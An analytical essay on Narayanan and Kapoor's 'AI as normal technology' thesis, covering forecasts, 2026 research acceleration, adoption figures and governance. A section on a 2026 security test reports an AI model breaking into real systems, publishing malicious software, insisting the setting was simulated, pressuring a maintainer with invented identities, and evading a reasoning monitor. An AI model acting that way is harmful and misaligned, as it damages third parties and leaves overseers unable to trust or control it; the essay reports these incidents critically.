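Narayanan and Kapoor look to earlier technologies by default to understand AI, but they deny that this makes its social effects predictable. They write in the guide that surprising social effects are typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, because such effects emerge from complicated interactions between the technology and the people using it. They call AI's social impact over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if AI capabilities stop improving.

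When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, chatbots had already had effects that most observers did not foresee. More people had taken up AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, than most observers expected. Some people had also developed or deepened delusions in long conversations with a chatbot, which the press has called "AI psychosis". Narayanan and Kapoor connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. They had discussed chatbots and mental health in *AI Snake Oil*, but by analogy with social media. They say that anticipating this general kind of problem is much easier than predicting which form it will take or how to prevent it.

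AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not materialised by September 2025. The American midterms of November 2026 brought a more mundane problem, inaccurate chatbot answers about voting. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. A voter who gets the wrong polling hours is harmed even though nobody set out to mislead them. None of this proves that manipulation was absent, because tracing a vote to an AI-written message would be about as hard as tracing a harm to a social media feed.

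Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* team, wrote "What 2026 looks like" in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo later conceded on a podcast with one of the two. One forecaster's record doesn't establish a rule, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are easier to predict than what people will do with them.

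Narayanan and Kapoor do make one big forecast about society, which is that it will change slowly. They think the habits of individual users change "slowly but predictably", while the reform of institutions is much harder to foresee. They can coherently claim to know roughly how long change will take without knowing what it will be, but AI companions are an awkward case for this view, because part of the surprise was how many people adopted them. People could start using them without any firm reorganising or any regulator giving approval. If social effects are as unpredictable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, one of the surprises could be similarly rapid adoption of something more consequential.

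### Slow in research: the GPT-5 episode

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had expected a leap were disappointed, and interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of the new readers had come round to their view because of this disappointment, and called that strange. They predict slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak new model is no evidence for their thesis. They add that a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it either.

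Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that one product should change readers' minds about the future of AI, and they did not think GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sometimes described the aim as usability, though the company's hype obscured this. GPT-5's automatic switching between models was progress in diffusion. OpenAI was also sending engineers to work with John Deere and farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor saw AI companies reluctantly accepting that they would have to build products and help customers use them, instead of relying on a superintelligence to do it all.

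Still, the disappointed readers made an understandable mistake. "AI will be slow" can refer to AI research or to what happens outside the laboratory, and people who are sceptical about one are often sceptical about the other. The essay also contributed to the confusion by including a subsection headed "Speed limits to progress in AI methods".

### Faster research in 2026

Research sped up in 2026. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It means, roughly, that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, takes far too many additions and multiplications to compute for large tables, although the similar determinant is easy to compute. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of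 the year". In December Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof. Before these results, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It noted that companies had aimed their training at these subjects, where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way. A new drug or teaching method takes longer to check than a proof.

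The best evidence about research on AI itself is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their public estimate is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

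The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested two explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration matters most for the superintelligence view, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

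The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives a more modest explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration could simply be a late version of the jump OpenAI made with reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so the industry is not moving at four times its old pace. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept it going, and METR has seen data on that question that nostalgebraist hasn't.

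Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed the estimate was correct and asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If the two contribute equally, and total progress becomes twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

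Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally and computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple it. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

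Thomas Kwa, also of METR and also giving a personal opinion, made a lower estimate (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa calculated from Anthropic's figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's estimate dates from July and Cotra's from November, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also shows how much the estimates depend on the model.

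Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the METR report as confirmation that recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz also notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by one unusually strong model on an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can use, are included.

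### What fast research does to the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows for fast research. They write that their argument about slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and that the pace of research is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". The thesis is mainly about how capabilities lead to effects. For example, Anthropic's models could improve four times as fast without any hospital changing its procedures.

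Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the number of AI papers is doubling in under two years, but doubt that progress is keeping pace. They argue that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field sidelined neural networks for decades and has now spent most of a decade on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. They also see the cost of computing power and growing secrecy among companies as obstacles. They thought AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, and wrote in the guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement.

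The "nowhere close" claim now looks much less plausible. Fourteen months later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and Cotra thinks it already has. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the following year. The argument about computing costs has also weakened, since progress doubled without faster growth in computing power.

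The argument about crowding is harder to judge, because METR measured benchmark scores, which could rise sharply while everyone keeps refining the same basic design. The word "gradual" is also still partly accurate, since AI has so far sped up human researchers a great deal but replaced few of them. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

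Narayanan and Kapoor can drop all these side claims and keep their thesis. They have partly done so, and Narayanan now tells audiences to take recursive self-improvement seriously. But fast research can still weaken their thesis indirectly if it leads to fast adoption, because regulators would then have less time to respond. They recognise this in the essay, where they call the rate at which people adopt new AI applications "a key metric to track".

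### Access, use and intensity of use

Many arguments about how fast AI is spreading mistakenly treat access as use. One widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object in the guide that Spotify began by invitation only, that Netflix required a subscription, and that a social network is of little use until other people join. ChatGPT's users in those first two months were also mainly people curious to try it. A year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million users, which the chart leaves out.

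People can adopt a technology and still use it little. The August 2024 survey behind the essay's figures found that 40 per cent of American adults had taken up generative AI within two years, whereas only 20 per cent had taken up personal computers within three. But personal computers were expensive, and people could try a chatbot for free. They used generative AI for so few of their working hours that the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, measured by hours of use, AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer did.

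Those figures are more than two years old and predate the wide use of coding agents. Newer figures look very different.

| Date | Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | American adults | 40% used generative AI | Any use |
| August 2024 | American workers | 0.5–3.5% of working hours | Intensity of use |
| 2025 | ChatGPT users | Under 1% a day chose a "thinking" model | Use of an available feature |
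| March 2026 | Technical workers | 2 times the value of work, against 1.3 a year earlier | Self-reported benefit |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic contributors | 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 | Output |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 12 times faster | Self-reported benefit |

The table's later rows cover a small and unusual group, so the table doesn't show a national trend. Technical workers took up AI early, and Anthropic's staff have models that nobody else can buy. Still, the 2026 rows show that AI use can become very intense within a couple of years where the work is digital and few rules limit adoption.

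Self-reports also need some discounting. The March 2026 figure comes from a survey that METR (2026) published in May. The same workers reported a median threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to overstate value. Finishing a task faster is worth less if the task hardly needed doing.

METR has also found that impressions can mislead. In its early 2025 experiment, developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) believed that AI was probably speeding developers up, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

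### Could enough capability remove the barriers?

Supporters of the superintelligence view can accept the points above about slow adoption and still reject the conclusion. They would say that these barriers hold back only today's AI, and that a capable enough AI would remove them. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress in a few years, and call it technological determinism. Calling it that doesn't refute it. Whether greater capability can remove a barrier depends on the kind of barrier.

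Some barriers are shortages of skilled work. In the essay's example, a social media company's recommendation system, the AI model is quite general, but engineers still have to write perhaps a million lines of ordinary code around it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this as a reason applications take time, but by 2026 AI was writing a great deal of ordinary code. AI could also come to do other slow work, such as adapting software to a particular firm or retraining its staff. A new firm could also organise itself around AI from the start, much as factory owners electrified quickest when they built new plants.

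Other barriers depend on people's decisions. A more capable model doesn't change who is liable when a patient dies, and regulators still have to approve its use as a medical device. People could relax those rules, and companies with a very good product would press them to. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions can govern AI requires only that people make those decisions.

More capable AI can even make a bottleneck worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that law and science are so competitive that AI mostly intensifies the competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, neither is better off, and the judge has to read them all.

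Cotra's estimate supports a similar point, although Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from it. If the estimate is right, AI made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast but only doubled their progress, because experiments still had to wait for computers. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to use AI and needed permission from hardly anyone. Most of the economy has to wait for more than computers. Cotra worries that the gain could compound as each better model speeds up the search for the next, in which case a barrier that reduces the gain from one round may not hold back progress for long.

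## Description, prediction and prescription in one sentence

The dispute over barriers is about the future, which is only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal technology." In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that the statement "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI as it is now, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how people ought to handle it. Someone could accept one of these and reject another, and the evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

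### The three claims

The description is that present-day AI is a tool under the control of the people and organisations using it. It would be false if current AI systems often pursued aims of their own, or if nobody could stop them when they went wrong. Test results, accident reports and records of how people use AI can all help test this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a note that they are not telling anyone how to think about a particular chatbot. A student may benefit from treating a chatbot as a tutor and still regard AI as a tool when studying its effects on society.

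Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep that control for the foreseeable future, and that AI's large effects on the economy will take decades. Their forecast extends to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but when they ask what comes after it, they answer "We do not know." They compare themselves with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They don't give a date when the forecast ends. If AI research keeps speeding up, the world they describe could arrive early, and the forecast would cover fewer years than they expected.

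The forecast also covers only the median outcome, the one in the middle if all possible futures were ranked from least to most disruptive and weighted by likelihood. Someone can therefore accept the forecast and still believe there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The median is an awkward summary, though, given Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. That remark suggests two clusters of futures, one slow and one very fast, with little in between. The median falls in the likelier cluster and gives almost no information about the other.

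Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they attach no probabilities to their forecast. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe offers neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so forecasters' probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The same objection might seem to undermine their own forecast, which treats electricity and the internet as similar past events. They could answer that history has several cases of a general-purpose technology spreading slowly and none of a machine takeover. I think this answer supports their forecast for the economy, but it gives much less support to their forecast that people will stay in control.

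These are two forecasts, one economic and one about safety. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base the economic forecast on barriers to diffusion and the safety forecast on control without alignment, and say that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic forecast has been more popular. People responsible for AI strategy in various industries told Narayanan and Kapoor that they already thought along these lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. An executive deciding how fast to buy AI needs only the economic forecast.

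The prescription is that people should govern AI as they govern other powerful general-purpose technologies, which means keeping control of it, building resilience and avoiding drastic measures. Whether this is right depends on how much would be lost under each policy if the forecast came true or if it failed, and on how much people value freedom against safety, so no measurement could show that it is right.

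Narayanan and Kapoor often combine the claims in a single phrase. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", which joins a factual claim ("can") to a value judgment ("should"). In the guide they write that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", because human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. On that reading, their prediction will come true only if enough people follow their prescription.

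### A security test in 2026

Events in 2026 cast some doubt on the description. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The testers gave it an exercise against a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The model published malicious software in a public library used by programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation.

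Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that the targets were part of the exercise. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the test with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each result without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm.

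Anthropic called the incidents serious but did not think they were a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* judges them more harshly, placing them at Level 2 on the institute's 0-to-4 scale of loss of control and listing deception and scheming among the behaviours. Some of the difference may come from which incidents each covers, because Anthropic's assessment leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which the same model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Accidental internet access can't explain that case, because the British testers had given the model access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

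Much of this is compatible with describing AI as a normal technology. Mythos 5 was doing the exercise people set it, and a machine doing its job in the wrong place because someone left a gate open is a familiar kind of industrial accident. The aftermath was familiar too. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, notified the affected organisations and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. It also believes that its new live monitors reliably block this behaviour. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80 per cent of the time. The rate for two newer models was roughly 30 per cent, which is better but still high.

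But Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the model, and here the outside defence failed and the model did not make up for it. Anthropic concludes that Claude should behave well even when the other layers fail, which is an argument for alignment. Detection was also slow. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed it. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the claim that the setting was simulated.

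The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. So I would keep the description but weaken it. People can still stop and correct these systems but, unlike users of most tools, they can't count on knowing at the time that a system has gone beyond its limits.

### Four ways to disagree

Someone could hold any of the following positions without contradiction.

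| Position | People control AI now | They will keep or gain control, and change will be slow | Govern AI like other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI is a few years away | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The forecast is probably right, but the remaining risk is too high | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nobody knows what is coming, so prepare for many outcomes | Accepts | Doubts | Accepts |
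| Control is poor today, but regulators will catch up | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Many people in the superintelligence camp think self-improving AI is near. They can agree that today's chatbots are tools, and the *AI 2027* story begins with tools. But they expect that description to be out of date soon.

A person can accept the forecast and reject the advice, just as a homeowner can expect no fire this year and still buy insurance. Others reject parts of the advice for unrelated reasons. In a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Paul Ohm (2026) says their forecast is probably right. But he thinks they rely too heavily on resilience, and would rather they focused on how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful. Derek Thompson also agrees with the essay only in part.

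Someone who doubts the forecast may like the advice because of that doubt. Resilience is a sensible policy for people who expect surprises, and someone certain that AI would stay under control would need it less. The instruction to remain in control would also be pointless if nobody could lose control.

The essay itself contains good precedents for the last position. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. These industries were not well controlled at the time, but it would have been correct to predict that regulation could bring them under control, as it did once companies had to bear the costs of their own accidents.

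### From "is" to "should"

Even if AI is like earlier technologies, it doesn't follow that people should treat it the same way. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that a conclusion about what people should do can't follow from facts alone. It also needs a premise about what is good or right.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't argue that societies handled earlier technologies well and should therefore do the same again, because they cite the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution and regulators' slow response to social media. They want people to use the same kinds of institutions, but to use them better.

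The description and the forecast give the prescription some support. If people can control AI, then advice to control it is at least feasible, and drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI lose much of their purpose, though they might still be worth having as insurance. The usual way to decide is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does 1,000. The restriction is worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000, so a forecaster who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would reach opposite conclusions.

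Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because they see no basis for choosing between such forecasters. People also disagree about the values. Some consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might exist in the future, including simulated ones, and a large enough number of such lives will outweigh every other consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting access to AI might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case the restriction in the example would have drawbacks and no benefit.

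Instead of the calculation, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a principle about legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state may not restrict freedom based on a contested belief that a reasonable person could reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain AI models would be such a restriction if the case for it depended on uncontrollable superintelligence. As evidence that people care about this principle, they cite the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed it thought the government was overstepping its authority for unconvincing reasons.

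"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends robustness, which means preferring policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their "should" on two premises, legitimacy and robustness, and neither relies on the claim that AI is normal. The principle of legitimacy requires only that people can reasonably doubt the superintelligence view, which they could do even if it were true. Robustness is advice for people who don't know which view is right. Someone could therefore give up the description and the forecast and keep most of the policy. This makes the advice easier to defend than it looks, but the famous sentence is misleading about the reasons for it.

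I have doubts about both premises. The principle of legitimacy protects the company that wants to build a model, but a person who thinks the model could kill her can also reasonably object to the risk. Towns refuse permission for chemical plants while experts still argue about the chance of a leak. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the state to justify restricting someone, but they need to say more about why a company doesn't also have to justify imposing a risk.

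Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of robustness counts against some of their own advice. They sort their resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help whatever happens. The fourth includes the open release of powerful models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Open release therefore fails the test of robustness, just as limits on access fail it if AI is normal. They still recommend open release, cautiously and with readiness to change course. That recommendation has to rest on their forecast, so a reader who doubts the forecast has good reason to accept only the other three groups.

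### Why "normal" blurs the claims

Readers easily miss these steps, partly because "normal" can both state a fact and express approval. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced the word's history in *The Taming of Chance* (1990). According to the extracts in Whiki's *Hacking 1990*, "normal" is an old word that took on its most common present meaning only in the 1820s, when European governments were starting to publish huge numbers of statistics about their people. The tables of crimes and suicides showed striking regularities from year to year. People near the middle of such a distribution came to count as normal, and those at the extremes as pathological.

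Hacking thought the word "normal" had always been ambiguous between fact and value, as when a doctor calls a scan normal. He found a further tension in the work of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, for whom the normal was both the existing average and a perfection towards which people might progress. He thought the word could stand for what is typical, for good health, or for a destiny that people choose, and he called it "one of the most powerful ideological tools of the twentieth century". He also noticed that people, unlike atoms, respond to how they are classified. Few want to be pathological, so most try to be normal and in doing so change what is normal. Believing that something is normal can therefore help to make it normal, which raises a separate problem for Narayanan and Kapoor.

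*Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) tested how far ordinary speakers mix the two senses. The study asked 92 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about 20 quantities, such as hours of daily television. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and a third group said what was normal. For television, the estimated average was 4 hours, the ideal about 2.3 and the normal amount about 3. For lies told in a week, the estimated average was about 24, the ideal fewer than 3 and the normal number about 8.

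The normal figure fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. In a statistical model that predicted the normal figure from the other two, the average had about twice the weight of the ideal. Cheating on taxes was one of the exceptions. People thought the normal amount was slightly above the average, although they considered the ideal much lower.

Bear and Knobe found a similar pattern without using the word "normal". They asked 101 other people whether various amounts were large or small, and estimated that an amount of television started to count as large at 3.83 hours, a little below the supposed average, though the ideal had much less influence here. In a study of how well short descriptions fitted categories such as "grandmother", 542 people judged a sweet grandmother who told stories and knitted to be a better example than a grumpier one whom people rated as more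 average.

In the experiment closest to the present case, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar and showed 302 people a hundred of them, for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones. The length that worked best varied independently of the most common length, so the researchers could separate the effect of what was common from the effect of what was good. They then asked some participants to adjust a picture until it showed a normal stagnar, and others to make it show an average one.

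The length people gave for a normal stagnar moved towards both the common length and the best length. The length they gave for an average stagnar moved slightly away from the best length. The participants could therefore tell the average apart from the ideal, but they combined the two when they heard "normal". The effect was modest, with the common and best lengths together explaining about 15 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

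Bear and Knobe did not ask about AI, and a normal amount of television is very different from a normal technology, but their results suggest how readers may interpret the phrase. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that institutions can govern AI, not that AI is average or ideal. A reader who hasn't seen their definition will probably take the phrase to mean both that AI is much like other technologies and that this is roughly how things should be. Someone who says only that AI is normal may therefore seem to be recommending a policy.

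### The dispute over the label

Several people who largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor still dislike the word "normal". In *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (Prospect, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman says he is deeply sympathetic to their argument but worries that the word implies AI systems behave as understandably as earlier technologies.

Zuckerman's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, it answered most questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" of farmers in South Africa, even when people asked about the weather. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that an engineer had made an error in the system prompt, the hidden instructions sent to a chatbot with each question. But Tufekci got their wording from Grok itself, which may have made it up. Zuckerman learned to program more than forty years ago, when computers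 were strictly logical and mistakes were the programmer's. He thinks a world in which people struggle to understand their own machines is not normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their claim is about how AI reaches society, not its inner workings. If Tufekci was right, people caused the Grok episode and could fix it. Still, a machine is harder to govern when nobody can trust its account of what it did. Anthropic faced the same problem after the security tests, and later wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

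Other readers call the label a misnomer because the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is so strange. Some readers understand Narayanan to expect that AI could one day make most of the big decisions in running a company, and "normal" seems a poor word for that. Machines in the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced physical labor, and people moved to mental work. If machines now do the mental work as well, that precedent is less reassuring. Some of these readers also think that an AI able to run a company might be conscious, which would raise the question of whether it had rights, a question that never came up with electricity.

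One answer is that a chief executive could rely on many narrow systems, none of them anything like a person. Narayanan and Kapoor can also say that a strange technology is still normal if institutions can govern it. That reply is consistent, but it uses "normal" in a sense far from its ordinary meaning.

Watters observes that the same two writers went from calling some AI "snake oil" to calling AI "normal", and asks whether the technology now works as advertised or whether people have got used to the false claims. She thinks "normal" implies that technology always moves towards progress, and draws on the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production*, about the corporate and military interests that shaped industrial automation in post-war America. In her view, the word hides those interests and makes AI look inevitable.

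Watters acknowledges that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is. She takes "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't mean that, and they reject inevitability as firmly as she does. They still disagree with her about prescription. They want governments to regulate AI and help it spread, for example by training workers and opening up public data, whereas Watters wants people to be able to refuse it. Someone could accept every factual claim in their essay and still side with her.

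Ohm gives the most enthusiastic defence of the label. He predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation": people will ask how anyone could call generative AI normal, and the answer will show how this view differs from the extraordinary claims of those who expect superintelligence. He also likes that the phrase accommodates many groups, including scholars of racial bias and state legislators, and thinks it could become as well known as "surveillance capitalism". He most values the phrase for putting the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike anything before it.

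The label covers so many people partly because it is vague. Ohm himself shows how people can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about policy. His point about the burden of proof works well for the forecast, because someone who predicts a break with all past experience should have to explain why. It works less well for the advice, because how much proof a precaution needs depends on its drawbacks and what it might prevent. A fire inspector, for example, doesn't have to prove that a building will burn before asking for a second exit.

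Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the word "normal" may have led some readers to think they considered AI's effects predictable. The title they would ideally have used, "AI as Technology", would have avoided the approving tone that bothers Watters, and it would not have suggested to Zuckerman that AI is easy to understand. But it would still have combined the description, the forecast and the advice, since "as" can refer both to what AI is and to how to treat it.

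## Ordinary and extraordinary government measures

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to treat AI like earlier technologies, and they assume that governments can do this with the methods they already use. "Governed by human institutions" could also have a weaker meaning, that institutions can govern AI by whatever means necessary. In that sense, a city that ends an epidemic by sealing its gates has governed the epidemic, even though it used an extraordinary measure.

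The normal technology thesis claims both that institutions can govern AI and that ordinary methods are enough to do it. The first claim follows from the many points between a laboratory and the public where institutions can intervene. The second is stronger, since institutions might be able to govern AI only by extraordinary methods. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim near the start of their 2025 essay, where they write that staying in control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Ordinary methods are enough only if the harms come slowly enough for agencies to respond and the first ones are small enough for a society to learn from.

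The essay's example of an ordinary response is the one to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and the markets kept operating. Ordinary measures also cover much that has little to do with safety. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, names research funding, immigration and regulated capitalism among the sources of American strength in technology, and sees a more immediate economic problem in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the market. Competition authorities could address that under existing laws.

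### Resilience and nonproliferation

Suppose a government fears that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon. A nonproliferation measure would forbid companies to publish powerful models as open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. A resilience measure would require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that an attacker with a chatbot's help still couldn't get the materials. The ban would stop working once somebody leaked, stole or independently built a comparable model, while screening would work equally well whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

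This is the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that even the high cost of training is no great obstacle to a state or a rich company. Malicious groups can simply ignore a licensing rule. Watching data centres gets harder as training gets cheaper, so governments would have to make the restrictions harsher just to keep them working. Nonproliferation would also leave a great many products running on a few models, and attackers could exploit a flaw in one model everywhere, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. (They argue as well that nonproliferation helps to produce the danger it fears, but that is a separate point.)

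Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution act before harm occurs, while liability and resilience deal with it afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly, because people can't tell what the risks are until they deploy a system. But a resilience measure such as DNA screening has to be in place before an attack, so resilience also requires some foresight. A government needs to foresee only the kind of harm, though, not which model will contribute to it.

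### Derek Thompson's objection

In his essay of 6 May 2026, Thompson accepts that AI is a normal technology in its effect on jobs. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation. He also counts an early period of "safety chaos" as normal, because regulators eventually caught up in meatpacking and coal mining.

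Thompson calls AI abnormal in the danger it poses. All general-purpose technologies bring risks that are hard to foresee from past patterns, but he thinks AI is worse in this respect because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers don't know about. He therefore supports "extraordinary" regulations that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

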